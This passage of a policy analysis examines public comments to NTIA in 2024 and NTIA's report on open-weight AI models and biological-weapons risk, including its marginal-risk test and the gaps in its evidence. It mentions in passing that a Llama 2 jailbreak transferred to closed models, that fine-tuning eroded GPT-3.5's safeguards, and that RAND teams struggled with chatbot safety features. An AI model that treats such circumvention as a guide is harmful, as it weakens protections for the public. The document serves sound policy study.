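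This advice is sensible, and many of these defences would also work against attackers who don't use AI. But a developer might have a dangerous model ready before the defences are in place. OpenAI's rule, taken literally, would then require the developer to withhold the weights, although the company never said so explicitly.

For biology, the proposal's main weakness is its cost threshold. OpenAI reasoned that cheaper models seemed much less likely to be catastrophic, even after likely advances in fine-tuning, and that assessments could use up a substantial part of a small developer's budget. That may be fair for language models, but a design tool such as Evo, which Johns Hopkins used as its main example, falls far below the threshold, so OpenAI's proposal would not have required anyone to assess it.

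OpenAI also had a commercial interest. It sells access to closed models, and a company that keeps its weights private can meet a demand for lasting safeguards much more easily than one that publishes them. It was fairly open about this interest. In its comment, it quoted its 2020 explanation for offering GPT-3 only through an API, which included the need to pay for its research as well as the ability to respond to misuse. However, the proposal would have burdened OpenAI while exempting most small competitors, and the company praised the government's voluntary approach to AI safety. Its best evidence for closed access was that it had helped disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its models, which it could not have done if they had held the weights. That evidence concerns cyberattacks, and OpenAI had no comparable case from biology.

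### Groups that relied less on biology

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, is mainly concerned that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. But MIRI (2024) thought that the most severe near-term dangers were probably cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and CBRN threats, such as an attacker using AI to engineer a pandemic. It argued that a model might be more useful than a search engine because it can adapt an explanation to a particular user and combine information in ways that a search engine cannot. These mechanisms are plausible, but MIRI cited no experiment showing that they help with biological weapons, and it agreed that current systems were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe.

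MIRI wanted developers to release weights only if they could be confident that the release would not cause significant harm. To check for biological misuse, a tester would try to get meaningful help with it from the model, using every feasible enhancement, including fine-tuning. If the tester failed, and had good reason to think the test had drawn out the model's full abilities, the weights might be safe to publish. But MIRI said nobody yet had a way to find the limits of a model's abilities, especially since people keep inventing ways to improve models after release.

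Together, these views would probably keep the weights of powerful future models private for a long time, even if the models passed every biological test, whereas OpenAI's process could allow their release. MIRI recognised that keeping weights private has a drawback, because outside researchers need access to models to make them safer. It suggested that the government fund ways for researchers to study the internals of powerful models without letting the weights spread.

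The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group, made a similar demand. It wanted better forecasts of when highly capable AI might arrive and measures to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The second request goes further than the Johns Hopkins proposal to prepare a control and hold it in reserve. But *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), CAIP's published summary, does not mention biology.

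Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was more concerned with rival states. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) argued that downloadable models let Chinese laboratories get around American limits on chip exports. The excerpts that CNAS published do not discuss biology, but one of the arguments about hacking also applies to it. Withers thought that models were still poor at sophisticated cyberattacks partly because little of the relevant training data was public, and that a state with private data could overcome that limit by fine-tuning an open-weight model. A state with private data on pathogens might do the same with a biological model, and controls on public databases would not stop it.

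MIRI and Withers also differed on how much time the government would have. MIRI observed that Mixtral 8x7B, released in December 2023, seemed to match GPT-3.5, which it dated to March 2022. From this it cautiously estimated that open-weight models were about two years behind. Withers thought the government might get more warning than that, because the gap could widen as training became more expensive, leading companies became more secretive and good training data became scarcer.

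Withers thought one potentially attractive strategy was to encourage the spread of American models that were level with Chinese ones or slightly ahead, and to discourage the spread of the most advanced American models. He did not call for a general ban. He also wanted people to test claims about the benefits and risks of downloadable models empirically wherever they could.

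## Which commenters said the biological evidence could not justify restrictions?

Withers wanted people to test claims about open weights wherever they could. Several academics and civil liberties groups told NTIA that nobody had shown that open weights make a biological attack more likely, and that the government should not limit publication until somebody did. Most relied on *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), which its authors finished a month before the deadline for comments. Sayash Kapoor, one of its two lead authors, had disputed the warning about Llama 2 at NTIA's launch event.

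### A six-step test for claims of risk

Kapoor and colleagues thought that researchers disagreed about open weights partly because they were looking at different parts of the problem. One study might show that a model gives accurate answers about dangerous pathogens, while another shows that the same answers are already online, and both can be right. They therefore listed six steps that a complete analysis should cover, adapted from the way computer security specialists think through possible attacks. They then checked one published study of each of seven kinds of misuse against the list. For biology, they chose the Llama 2 experiment by Gopal and colleagues.

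| Step | What an analysis should cover | Verdict on the Llama 2 study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who might misuse a model, how, and with what resources | Clear: untrained people could obtain a pandemic pathogen |
| 2. Existing risk | How great the danger is without open-weight models | Missing |
| 3. Existing defences | What already stands in an attacker's way, and how well it works | Partial: covers scarce expertise and existing immunity, but not controls on buying materials or DNA synthesisers |
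| 4. Marginal risk | What open weights add to the internet and closed models | Missing: no comparison with the internet, and no analysis of how people get around closed models' safeguards |
| 5. New defences | How easily society could respond to the added risk | Missing: proposes legal liability and insurance without evidence that they would work |
| 6. Assumptions | What the conclusion depends on, and how uncertain it is | Missing: does not examine how models will improve, or how far the internet could help an attacker |

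The steps depend on one another. If a model teaches someone how to order the DNA for a virus, that may hardly matter when every supplier screens its orders well, but it could matter a great deal when some suppliers don't screen at all. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so nobody can work out the added risk from the answers alone.

The verdict on the fourth step is right. The criticism on the sixth is also fair, since a forecast about future models needs an argument about how they will improve. But Kapoor and colleagues stressed that a study with a missing step can still be correct, though it does not show on its own that open weights increase the risk to society.

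They said little about biology themselves. They wrote preliminary six-step assessments for two other dangers, automated searches for software flaws and fake intimate images, but not for biological weapons. In a footnote on the RAND and OpenAI experiments, they reported that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for an attack. The two experiments were too small to support that conclusion. Both would have done better than the Llama 2 study on the fourth step of the assessment, though neither compared an open-weight model with a closed one.

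### The comment by 21 researchers

On 27 March 2024, a group of 21 researchers sent NTIA a short comment based on this framework. They included Percy Liang of Stanford, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study. In the comment, which Stanford HAI (2024) published, they reported that the studies in six of the seven areas, including biosecurity, gave no persuasive evidence of marginal risk.

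The "six of seven" figure is based on only one study per area. Of the comment's 21 signatories, 16 had helped write the original paper, so the comment is not an independent check on the framework.

The exception was child sexual abuse material, for which a 2023 study by Thiel and colleagues had covered all six steps. They traced most computer-generated abuse images to Stable Diffusion, a family of image models with public weights, and explained why developers could not reliably watermark or monitor what people made with them. Photorealistic computer-generated images were still less than 1 percent of the abuse material on the forums they examined. The researchers who assessed the study therefore did not require a harm to be widespread before accepting the evidence, though this one had already begun.

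They concluded that NTIA had too little evidence to make a decisive recommendation about the risks. They accepted that concern about other kinds of misuse was "warranted", but thought that substantive requirements for developers should be based on substantial empirical evidence. In the meantime, they wanted the government to fund research on marginal risk and to consider requiring developers to disclose more.

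Even for abuse images, where they found the evidence persuasive, the researchers did not ask NTIA to restrict weights. They thought the best time to intervene might be after a model's release. On this view, evidence of marginal risk is necessary for a restriction but may not be sufficient. The government would also have to show that restricting weights works better than other measures, such as screening DNA orders in the case of biology.

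### The Center for Democracy & Technology on biological weapons

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), the advocacy group that had hosted the launch event, told NTIA that no one had yet clearly shown that foundation models add to the risk of CBRN weapons, and it gave several reasons to doubt that they do.

In 1997 the Department of Justice reported that anyone who wanted to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction could easily find detailed instructions in books and on the internet. CDT thought this was still true, and that the RAND and OpenAI experiments confirmed it for biology. However, a report on bomb-making provides little evidence about viruses, which take quite different skills to produce.

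CDT also noted that nobody had published comparable research on chemical or nuclear weapons, and thought it reasonable to assume that the results would be similar. This assumption may be correct, but CDT made it without evidence, which it criticises others for doing in the same comment.

CDT was more persuasive about the practical barriers to an attack. It argued that attackers mostly lack materials, equipment and organisation, so better information might not make an attack more likely. It cited a paper by Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins who also worked for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns about catastrophic risks from AI. Montague had concluded that malicious people with few resources could not produce the kind of biological agent he was considering. His conclusion supports CDT's point about lone amateurs but does not cover well-funded groups.

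If materials and laboratories are the real obstacle, it makes sense to guard them. CDT cited a law review article in which Guha and colleagues asked whether the world would soon have more open-weight models, more laboratories able to make pathogens, or more suppliers of the raw materials. If the number of models grows fastest, the government may be better able to control the laboratories and suppliers. CDT added that experts at a 2023 meeting hosted by the Rockefeller Foundation had made six biosecurity proposals, only one of which concerned guardrails on language models. The others included DNA screening, earlier detection of outbreaks and new laboratory safety norms. This is decent support for putting most of the effort into other measures, though the experts evidently wanted the guardrails too.

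CDT also worried that restrictions could make people less safe. Biologists use AI to watch for new pathogens and develop treatments, so a rule that slowed their work might leave defences weak for longer. CDT did not estimate the size of this effect.

CDT was less reassuring about small specialised models. It argued that models such as Evo, which has only seven billion parameters, could produce outputs at least as harmful as those of larger models and were much harder to contain. Johns Hopkins also cited Evo, arguing that the government should prepare controls.

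### Safeguards that fail in closed models too

The executive order treated the removal of safeguards as a particular danger of open weights. CDT replied that closed models have much the same weakness. It cited an experiment in which even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 noticeably more likely to give harmful answers. A fair estimate of marginal risk therefore has to compare an open-weight model with closed models whose safeguards can also fail.

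CDT conceded that open-weight models still differ from hosted services in an important way, because their publishers cannot respond to misuse by changing filters or blocking accounts. Microsoft changed its filters after people used one of its services to make fake sexual images of Taylor Swift. ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service, blocked the account of someone who used it to imitate President Biden in automated phone calls.

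These remedies take effect after the harm, which makes them less useful for biology. Blocking an account limits the damage from someone who makes hundreds of fake images, but it might come too late to stop someone who needs only a few good answers. However, an attacker would probably need weeks or months of help, as RAND's planning teams had, which would give the company some chance to notice. CDT did not examine whether these remedies would work for biological weapons.

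### The First Amendment

CDT also had a legal reason for putting the burden of proof on the government. In disputes over export controls on encryption, federal appeals courts had held that the First Amendment's protection of speech covers software source code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), one of these courts wrote that a government restricting such speech must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will reduce them directly. If courts applied this standard to model weights, a plausible forecast about future models might not be enough to defend a restriction.

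It is uncertain whether courts would protect model weights as they have protected source code. CDT admitted that courts might consider it important that people can read source code but cannot understand billions of numbers by reading them. It suggested that weights might deserve even more protection than code, because they reflect a vast amount of human language and people use them to write, learn and do research. CDT also relied on a second appeals court opinion, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, which the court had since withdrawn.

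CDT expected courts to be most hostile to a rule that required developers to get a licence before publishing weights. American courts presume that such "prior restraints" are unconstitutional and are more accepting of rules that apply after publication. This is a serious problem for biosecurity, because restricting weights helps most before they are published. CDT thought a duty to notify the government before a model's release might survive if officials needed the information to act in time, but it was unsure how a court would decide.

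Chilson and Whitehair (2024) of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, took a harder line in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, arguing that anyone who publishes weights has a protected interest in doing so. They quoted a 1996 ruling on encryption in which the judge said that even technical information about building a hydrogen bomb is speech. The government can still restrict such information, as it can other protected speech, if its reasons are strong enough.

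Chilson and Whitehair did not discuss biology. They wanted the law to punish people who misuse models rather than regulate the models, much as the rules for power stations are not designed to prevent every harmful use of electricity. This works reasonably well for their example of a lender that uses AI to discriminate, because a court can fine the lender and compensate the customer. It is hard to see how it would work for a pandemic, because the threat of prison may not deter an attacker who expects to die, and no court could repair the damage.

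### Groups that argued from other harms

Two days before the deadline, nearly 50 organisations and academics sent a joint letter to the Secretary of Commerce, according to Mozilla (2024), which organised it with CDT. The letter warned against broad export controls. The Open Source Initiative's *Letter to U.S. Commerce Secretary Raimondo urging protection of openness and transparency* (2024) summarises its demands that policy preserve the benefits of open models, rest on "clear evidence of marginal risks", and address well-defined risks in a tailored way. Creative Commons' *CC Joins Civil Society Letter Urging U.S. to Support Openness and Transparency* (2024) quotes the signatories' statement that openness may sometimes make the risks of AI worse.

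Two of the signatories, the technology policy groups Public Knowledge and New America's Open Technology Institute, also filed their own comments. Both groups applied the idea of marginal risk mainly to harms other than biological weapons.

Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, used the example of disinformation, which people can also produce with Photoshop or a closed model. They also distinguished truly dual-use systems from general language models, using a software example. In a truly dual-use system, they wrote, the useful purpose itself creates the danger, as when a program that finds security flaws in order to fix them can also help someone exploit them. A general language model's dangerous uses come from its broad ability with language. They thought the government should be careful not to burden general tools merely because someone might misuse them.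 A biological design tool looks more like the program that finds security flaws, so their argument against such burdens applies less strongly to it than to a chatbot.

In *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) asked policymakers to identify "measurable and foreseeable harms" and not just risks. They feared that vague talk of safety would frighten legislators into undervaluing openness. They accepted that open-weight models were measurably contributing to child sexual abuse material, the same exception that the 21 researchers made. Biological harms that have not yet happened could still count as "foreseeable", but Trivedi and Meysenburg did not explain how precise a forecast would have to be.

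These comments show that digital rights groups widely supported the demand for evidence, but they add very little to what was known about AI and biological weapons.

### Shared sources and interests

CDT quoted a December 2023 letter to the director of NIST in which the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology complained that findings in AI research were "often self-referential" and had not benefited from expert criticism. CDT thought earlier papers on AI and biological weapons had this fault, because they cited one another for the existence of the risk or cited sources that did not support the claim. As evidence, it cited a blog post whose author had checked the biological citations in one influential policy paper, as well as Kapoor and colleagues.

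The committee's leaders had complained about unsupported claims of AI's benefits as well as its risks, and about research that had not been peer reviewed. By that standard, a blog post is a weak source too. The supporters of open weights also relied heavily on one another. CDT, Public Knowledge, the Open Technology Institute and the 21 researchers all cited Kapoor and colleagues, and two of that paper's 25 authors worked at CDT, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of comments suggests. Still, the Llama 2 study did lack a control group.

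Some of these commenters had a stake in the outcome. The Kapoor paper had co-authors at Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, and at Hugging Face and GitHub, which host models and code that other people share. They wrote that the views were their own and not necessarily their employers'. Many of the academics need weights for their research on AI models. The Abundance Institute was building its own tools on Mixtral 8x7B, and told NTIA that a cheap open-weight model let it run more experiments per donor dollar. These interests don't make the commenters' arguments wrong, just as OpenAI's interest in closed models doesn't discredit its case for testing.

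### Whether the evidence could arrive in time

A government that waits for proof of harm may get it too late. This had already happened with images. Researchers could show that Stable Diffusion was contributing to child sexual abuse material because people were already using it to make such material, and by then nobody could withdraw the model. Kapoor and colleagues said much the same about fake intimate images of adults. They thought it was generally not feasible to stop the spread of image models, since many can run on a phone or laptop, and they expected people to keep misusing them however safe later models became. Johns Hopkins wanted the government to prepare controls in advance so that the same thing would not happen with biology.

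The best reply to the demand for evidence is to begin testing now, because evidence of marginal risk need not come from an attack. Kapoor and colleagues criticised the Llama 2 study for failing to compare the model with the internet, and researchers can make that comparison before a release. OpenAI had done so with a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. Researchers can also test the best closed models, which would give some warning of what open-weight models may do later. CDT accepted that open-weight models might one day create a material risk, and asked the government to start building ways to tell whether a future model had crossed that threshold.

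But these commenters did not propose requiring developers to run such tests before publishing weights. Without that requirement, a developer could release a model that nobody had tested for biological misuse, and the lack of evidence would count against restricting it.

CDT also set a standard that no test could easily meet. It argued that even if models gave bad actors more practical knowledge than the internet, it would not be clear that an attack had become more likely, because materials and logistics would still hold attackers back. That could well be true, but an experiment can measure only how well people do a task, not how likely they are to carry out an attack. A determined sceptic could therefore reject every result obtained before a release. None of these commenters said how large an effect, in what kind of experiment, would change their minds.

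CDT's choice of baseline raises a similar problem. It wanted NTIA to compare new models with the smaller ones people could already download. This is sensible for a single decision, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already public. Over many releases, though, each model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any single release looking like a serious risk.

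How much evidence the government should require also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that publishing a dangerous model would do 100 times as much damage as withholding a safe one. Withholding a model would then do less expected damage than publishing it whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1 percent. Nobody in March 2024 could have ruled out a probability that high for future models, so on these numbers the lack of a demonstrated risk would not be enough to justify publishing them.

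The figure of 100 is invented, however, and anyone who imagines a bad enough pandemic can use the same calculation to justify withholding almost any model. These commenters therefore had good reason to insist on evidence about the probability, but that does not settle how to value the two mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework cannot settle it either, because it does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks or count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed.

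## How did NTIA weigh the biological evidence?

NTIA accepted the idea of marginal risk that Kapoor and colleagues had promoted, and turned it into a test with three conditions. Davidson, the head of NTIA, had already mentioned two of the comparisons in his talk that March, with closed models and with widely available information. By July NTIA had added a third, with open-weight models that people can already download.

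Commenters who supported the approach wanted very different policies. NTIA quoted 17 of them in a note to its *Background* chapter, where the test appears. One was Databricks, which publishes open-weight models. It thought the benefits of such models substantially outweighed their marginal risks, so developers should be free to release even the most advanced ones. Another was the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the only biosecurity group among the 17, which wanted the government to prepare controls.

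### The three conditions

NTIA's stated purpose was to avoid restricting open-weight models more tightly than other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met all of these conditions:

- The risk is greater with open weights than with a closed model of the same kind.
- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the executive order's definition, such as those with fewer than ten billion parameters.
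- It comes from models that developers will release in the future, and goes beyond the risk from weights that are already public.

The last condition matters most when the government is considering restricting a release, because a restriction can do little about weights people already have. NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. For example, if a hospital could work just as well with an older open-weight model, a new one would bring it no marginal benefit.

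To see how the conditions work together, suppose researchers give several groups of 100 novices the same planning task and give each group a different tool.

| Tool | Novices who succeed, out of 100 | Extra successes with the new open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 10 | 5 |
| Closed model | 11 | 4 |
| Open-weight model already released | 12 | 3 |
| New open-weight model | 15 | |

The new model meets all three conditions, but the smallest difference is the one that matters for a restriction. If the government kept the new weights private, the novices would not have to go back to web search. They could use the best tool still available, and 12 of them would succeed. The restriction would therefore prevent three successes:

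15 − max(10, 11, 12) = 3

The new model produces 50% more successes than web search, but withholding it would prevent only three of the five extra successes.

Differences this small are very hard to measure. Researchers would need roughly 2,000 novices in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 12 and 15 percent at the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Even the difference between 10 and 15 percent would take about 700 in each group. OpenAI's experiment had about 25 in each. NTIA acknowledged that risks meeting all three conditions were difficult to assess with current evidence, and the need for such large samples would by itself make them hard to assess.

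Like the baseline that the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) had proposed, the third condition can also miss a large increase that builds up over several models. If two later models raised the number of successes to 18 and then 21, each would add only three, but the total would be more than double the ten successes with web search.

### When a closed model is just as dangerous

Now suppose that 15 novices succeed with the closed model too. The difference between the closed model and the new open-weight model falls from 4 to 0, so the new model poses no marginal risk under NTIA's test, even though it is still considerably more helpful than web search.

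NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open-weight model, and wrote that both kinds of risk need managing.

The same numbers show why this caveat is needed. If the government restricts only the new open-weight model, 15 novices can still succeed with the closed one. If the closed model's developer improves its safeguards but the new weights are public, 15 can still succeed with the open model. The number falls to 12 only if the open model is restricted and the closed model's safeguards are improved. Each model seems to add no risk as long as the other is available, so officials who assessed them separately could excuse both.

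A comparison made on the day of release can understate the risk of an open-weight model, because the closed model may change later. Its developer might improve its safeguards a month after the release, so that only 11 novices succeed with it. The new open-weight model would then have a marginal effect of three successes, which it did not have at release, and nobody could withdraw it.

The marginal risk of open weights also depends on the closed model's safeguards, and is larger when those safeguards work better. But releasing weights can weaken them. NTIA noted that people who experiment with open weights may discover ways to exploit closed models, and gave the example of a jailbreak for Llama 2 that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. A release that had this effect would make the closed model more dangerous, and so make the release's own marginal risk look smaller. A fair comparison would use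 the closed model as it would have been without the release.

### The two reasons for concern about weapons

NTIA discussed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in less than two pages. It did not address the three conditions one by one or estimate any of the differences. It wrote that open weights "could potentially exacerbate" the risk of non-experts making or using such weapons, and gave two reasons.

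The first reason is that open weights are available to people who could not build an advanced model themselves and cannot get the same help from a closed one, either because it lacks the ability or because they can't get past its safeguards. NTIA thought language models could supply "dual-use" information, by which it meant information that is not itself sensitive but could support the creation of a weapon. The models could also act as chemistry experts and laboratory assistants, and fine-tuning open-weight models on specialist data might increase the risk.

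NTIA considered whether developers could reduce the difference between open-weight and closed models by weakening a model's ability to produce dangerous information before they publish it. It thought this might work, but said there was limited technical understanding of how well different safeguards perform, and that closed models might still have significant extra protection.

The second reason is that open weights are easy to distribute. People can share the original model, altered versions of it and instructions for exploiting it without the developer's knowledge. The example of the 100 novices measures how much a model helps each group, but not how many people could obtain it. A release that helped each user only slightly could still matter if it reached many more people with bad intentions, and none of the experiments available in 2024 measured that.

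### Biological design tools

The second condition does not fit biological design tools well. NTIA's test does not count a risk as marginal if models with fewer than ten billion parameters pose it equally. Most design tools were below that size, so under the test they are part of the baseline officials use to judge larger models. But in the passage on weapons, NTIA also wanted to discuss capable design tools of any size as a danger in their own right.

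NTIA's concern about small design tools was reasonable, but its test had no clear way to account for it. If such a tool turned out to be very dangerous, its existence would make a larger model with the same ability look less worrying under the second condition. The test would also not cover the small tool itself, because the tool would fall outside the executive order's definition.

NTIA was also somewhat careless about the size of biological design tools. It cited Evo and AlphaFold 3 in the note to its remark that design tools above ten billion parameters were beginning to appear, but acknowledged in two other notes that Evo was below the threshold.

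### Barriers beyond information

NTIA then argued, much as CDT had, that information may not be the hardest part of making a weapon, because someone still has to do the laboratory work. The risk also depends on how easily people can get the materials, whether they have a reason to try, and what the law prohibits. NTIA wanted experts to assess the effect of open-weight models within this whole process.

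That is good advice, but it can be too reassuring. If only one in 50 people with a workable plan could make the weapon (another invented number), then with the older open-weight model, 12 of every 100 novices would have a workable plan and about 0.24 per 100 would make the weapon. With the new model, those figures would be 15 and 0.30. The laboratory barrier makes both success rates small, but the new model still increases the risk by a quarter.

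If the new model also helped in the laboratory, so that one in 25 planners succeeded, the result would be 0.60, two and a half times the risk with the older model. So the difficulty of laboratory work is a good reason to think the overall risk is low, but it is little help in estimating how much a new model would change that risk, which depends on whether the model helps with the laboratory work too.

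### "Remains unclear" and "no uplift"

NTIA made two statements about current models that are difficult to reconcile. Under accessibility, it wrote that how much weapons-related information people can get from open-weight models, compared with closed models and search engines, "remains unclear". A few paragraphs later, comparing models with public information on the internet, it wrote: "No current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks".

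If no model offers any uplift over the internet, the comparison with search engines is clear. Open-weight models then fail the second condition, and current models pose no marginal risk of this kind. If the comparison is unclear, nobody knows whether open-weight models meet the condition, and the sensible next step is to find out.

The word "unclear" fits the evidence much better. It is uncertain which tasks NTIA meant by "these tasks", since the previous sentence refers broadly to "CBRN activity" and to models becoming better laboratory assistants. If NTIA meant to include laboratory help, no experiment cited in the passage had tested it.

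NTIA's flat statement may have come from the RAND study, although NTIA did not cite RAND for it. RAND's summary of the study said that existing language models "did not measurably change the risk" of a biological attack. That is already a strong claim for an experiment on written plans that could detect only differences of about one point or more on a nine-point scale. NTIA's claim is broader, because RAND had tested two language models from the summer of 2023, while NTIA was writing about every current model in July 2024. By then developers had released Llama 3 and AlphaFold 3, both of which NTIA mentions elsewhere in its report.

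In a note to its chapter on policy options, NTIA also quoted Johns Hopkins on the gaps in the research, including the lack of any published evaluation of design tools such as Evo. Given those gaps, NTIA could reasonably have said that nobody had demonstrated uplift from these tools, but it had no basis for saying that they offered none.

NTIA cited no study to support the claim in the note attached to the no-uplift sentence. The note contains only "one counterpoint", AlphaFold's ability to predict how proteins fold, and a reference to a Google DeepMind article about it. NTIA may have meant that AlphaFold gives scientists something they could not find by searching the internet. That is true, but it does not show that AlphaFold helps anyone make a weapon. Still, a claim about all current models needs support, and NTIA offered only a possible exception.

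The rest of the report suggests that NTIA did not really rely on its flat statement of no uplift. In its summary of risks and benefits, it listed as an open question how far open weights lower the barrier to making, spreading and using CBRN material. It also concluded that the evidence was insufficient in both directions, which would be an odd conclusion about weapons if it were confident that models gave no help. The no-uplift statement is probably best read as an overstatement in a passage otherwise full of "could" and "may".

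Public Knowledge, a digital rights group that supports open weights and had commented in the inquiry, praised NTIA for concluding that many of the supposed justifications for restrictions "are not supported by concrete evidence". That is accurate but covers only half of NTIA's conclusion, since NTIA did not rule out restrictions later.

### What the endnotes support

In its passage on weapons, NTIA cited only one experiment that compared people with and without a language model, the RAND study. It cited the study three times there and once just before, in its general discussion of public safety. The web version of the report contains one more citation. The study supports some of the statements for which NTIA cited it much better than others.

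| Note | What NTIA wrote | How well the RAND study fits |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | It may be difficult to monitor what people do to open weights unless they publish the altered model | Poorly: RAND did not study altered weights |
| 43 | Language models can provide dual-use information and act as chemistry experts and laboratory assistants, and people can fine-tune open-weight ones on specialist data | Partly: RAND's teams sought information from chatbots, but did no laboratory work or fine-tuning |
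| 44 | It is unclear how open-weight models compare with closed models and search engines | Partly: RAND's comparison with the internet was inconclusive, and it did not compare open weights with closed ones |
| 51 | Earlier evaluations may not cover all the relevant models | Well: RAND tested only two |
| 52 (web version only) | Making a pathogen, toxin or chemical agent takes expertise and equipment | Weakly: RAND's teams only wrote plans |

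In the PDF, note 52 instead cites a 2023 paper on AlphaFold by Terwilliger and colleagues, whose title states that its predictions do not replace the experimental determination of protein structures. The claim the note is meant to support is hardly controversial, but the paper shows that computers can't do everything a laboratory can, which is not evidence about how hard it is to make a pathogen.

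NTIA could have used the RAND study where it was more relevant, to support its uncited statement that the user's technical expertise might change the comparison between open-weight and closed models. In that study, Mouton and colleagues found that the make-up of a team seemed to affect its score more than access to a language model did, as Walsh reported in March 2024. They had added their team of language-model specialists partway through, after noticing that some of the other teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features.

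Several of the other notes give only weak support to the sentences they accompany. NTIA wrote that "some experts" worry about the untraceable spread of open weights, but cited only a 2023 paper by Jonas Sandbrink. It also warned about future models that are trained on confidential weapons data or are better at multi-step reasoning. For this it cited a privacy group's comment, a study of privacy risks in machine learning, and a law review article on orders to delete models. These sources are relevant to the risk of a model disclosing confidential training data, but they have little to do with reasoning or weapons. The quotation from Johns Hopkins about fine-tuning Evo is also out of place.

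Some of the problems look like clerical errors. Later in the PDF, NTIA wrote that Evo seemed to fit most of the definition of a dual-use foundation model, but the note to this claim cites systems that generate images and video. Those citations belong to a sentence slightly further on, and the next several notes are misplaced in the same way. Most of what NTIA wrote about weapons was cautious, and faulty notes don't make those cautious statements wrong. But much of the passage relied on one small experiment.

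### The missing experiments

None of the report's 286 endnotes refers to OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4, although it was larger than RAND's. NTIA almost certainly knew about the experiment, because OpenAI described it in its written comment, and Johns Hopkins and CDT discussed it in theirs. NTIA cited OpenAI's comment twice, once on state-linked hackers and once on the uncertainty of catastrophic risks, and also cited a page about the company's Preparedness Framework. It gave no reason for leaving out the experiment.

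The omission matters because OpenAI gave its experts a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, which was a better stand-in for an open-weight model without safeguards than either of RAND's chatbots. The experts' higher scores were not statistically significant after correction, so NTIA could not have cited them as proof of uplift. But the scores would have been a good reason to write "unclear", and would have made it much harder to defend the statement that no current model offers uplift.

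NTIA also left out the Llama 2 experiment by Gopal and colleagues. That study had no internet-only group, so it could not have settled the question of marginal risk, but it was the only one of the three experiments that definitely used an open-weight model.

### Evidence that arrives after release

NTIA recognised that its test was difficult to apply in time. Most researchers study models that developers have already released. Their results provide a baseline and some idea of what future models will be able to do, but researchers cannot use them to measure in advance what a future release will add. Unless research and monitoring improved, NTIA wrote, evidence that would justify restricting weights "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released". It added that measuring marginal risk would be extremely difficult even with perfect predictions of how well future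 models would perform.

This is a serious problem for a test meant to guide restrictions, which work best before a release, and the third condition makes it worse. Suppose a developer publishes the new open-weight model from the earlier example before anyone has tested it, and a year later researchers show that 15 of 100 novices succeed with it. By then the model is part of the baseline. If another developer is about to release a model with which 15 novices would also succeed, the difference is zero, so the second model poses no marginal risk. Under the test, the danger the researchers found in the first model is no longer a reason to restrict anything.

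Their evidence would still help officials judge what a more capable model might do, and how much to spend on other defences such as screening DNA orders. But it could not support a restriction on the tested model.

The phrase "closed or open" allows for the possibility that researchers will find a dangerous ability in a closed model before an open-weight model catches up. In its executive summary, NTIA worded the warning slightly differently, saying that the evidence might arise only after such models "have been developed or released". The difference matters in practice because a developer can still withhold a model that it has built and tested but not published.

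This works only if dangerous abilities appear in closed models before open ones. With language models in 2024, they generally did. But in a note to its chapter on competition and research, NTIA quoted a comment from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that most current biological design tools "are open models developed by academic labs". A dangerous ability might therefore appear first in an open tool, which people might already have downloaded by the time anyone could detect the ability.

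## Why did the report recommend monitoring and not restriction?

NTIA compared three policies: restricting access to powerful models, monitoring them while building the ability to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring for dual-use foundation models as a class and did not separately assess restricting only biological models.

### The three options

| Option | What it could involve | Arguments for | Arguments against |
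|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Bans on publishing weights, export controls, licences, release in stages | Attackers and rival states would find it harder to adapt powerful models | Less research and transparency; investment may move abroad; other countries may publish anyway; possible First Amendment problems |
| Monitor and stay able to respond | Tests, audits, research, and staff who can act on the results | Keeps the benefits of open weights; allows targeted measures; gives the government time to build expertise | Expensive for the government; a burden on companies; disclosures could expose trade secrets; may not reduce the risks much |
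| Accept or promote openness | Leaving the matter to industry, or favouring open models through subsidies and government purchasing | Lightest regulatory burden; helps small businesses, academics and safety researchers | The government would understand the risks less well and be less able to reduce them; promotion could make them worse |

As its leading example of a benefit of restriction, NTIA said that limits on models trained on biological data might make biological weapons harder to design, produce, acquire and use. In the case against the third option, promoting openness, it warned that anyone from a foreign government to "amateur technologists" could use an unrestricted model that creates new biological threats. It did not list slower biomedical research among the drawbacks of restriction, although the Center for Democracy & Technology had raised that concern.

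In its note on the leading example, NTIA oddly quoted only the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's remarks on the lack of research, including research on design tools such as Evo. That lack is a good reason to do the research, but it does not show that a restriction would prevent anything.

### The argument for monitoring

NTIA did not lay out its reasoning as a formal argument. Its comparison of the options and its final advice, which also appears online as NTIA's *Recommendations*, contain five main premises:

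- The evidence is too weak to show either that restrictions are appropriate now or that they never will be.
- Restrictions would harm research, competition and transparency.
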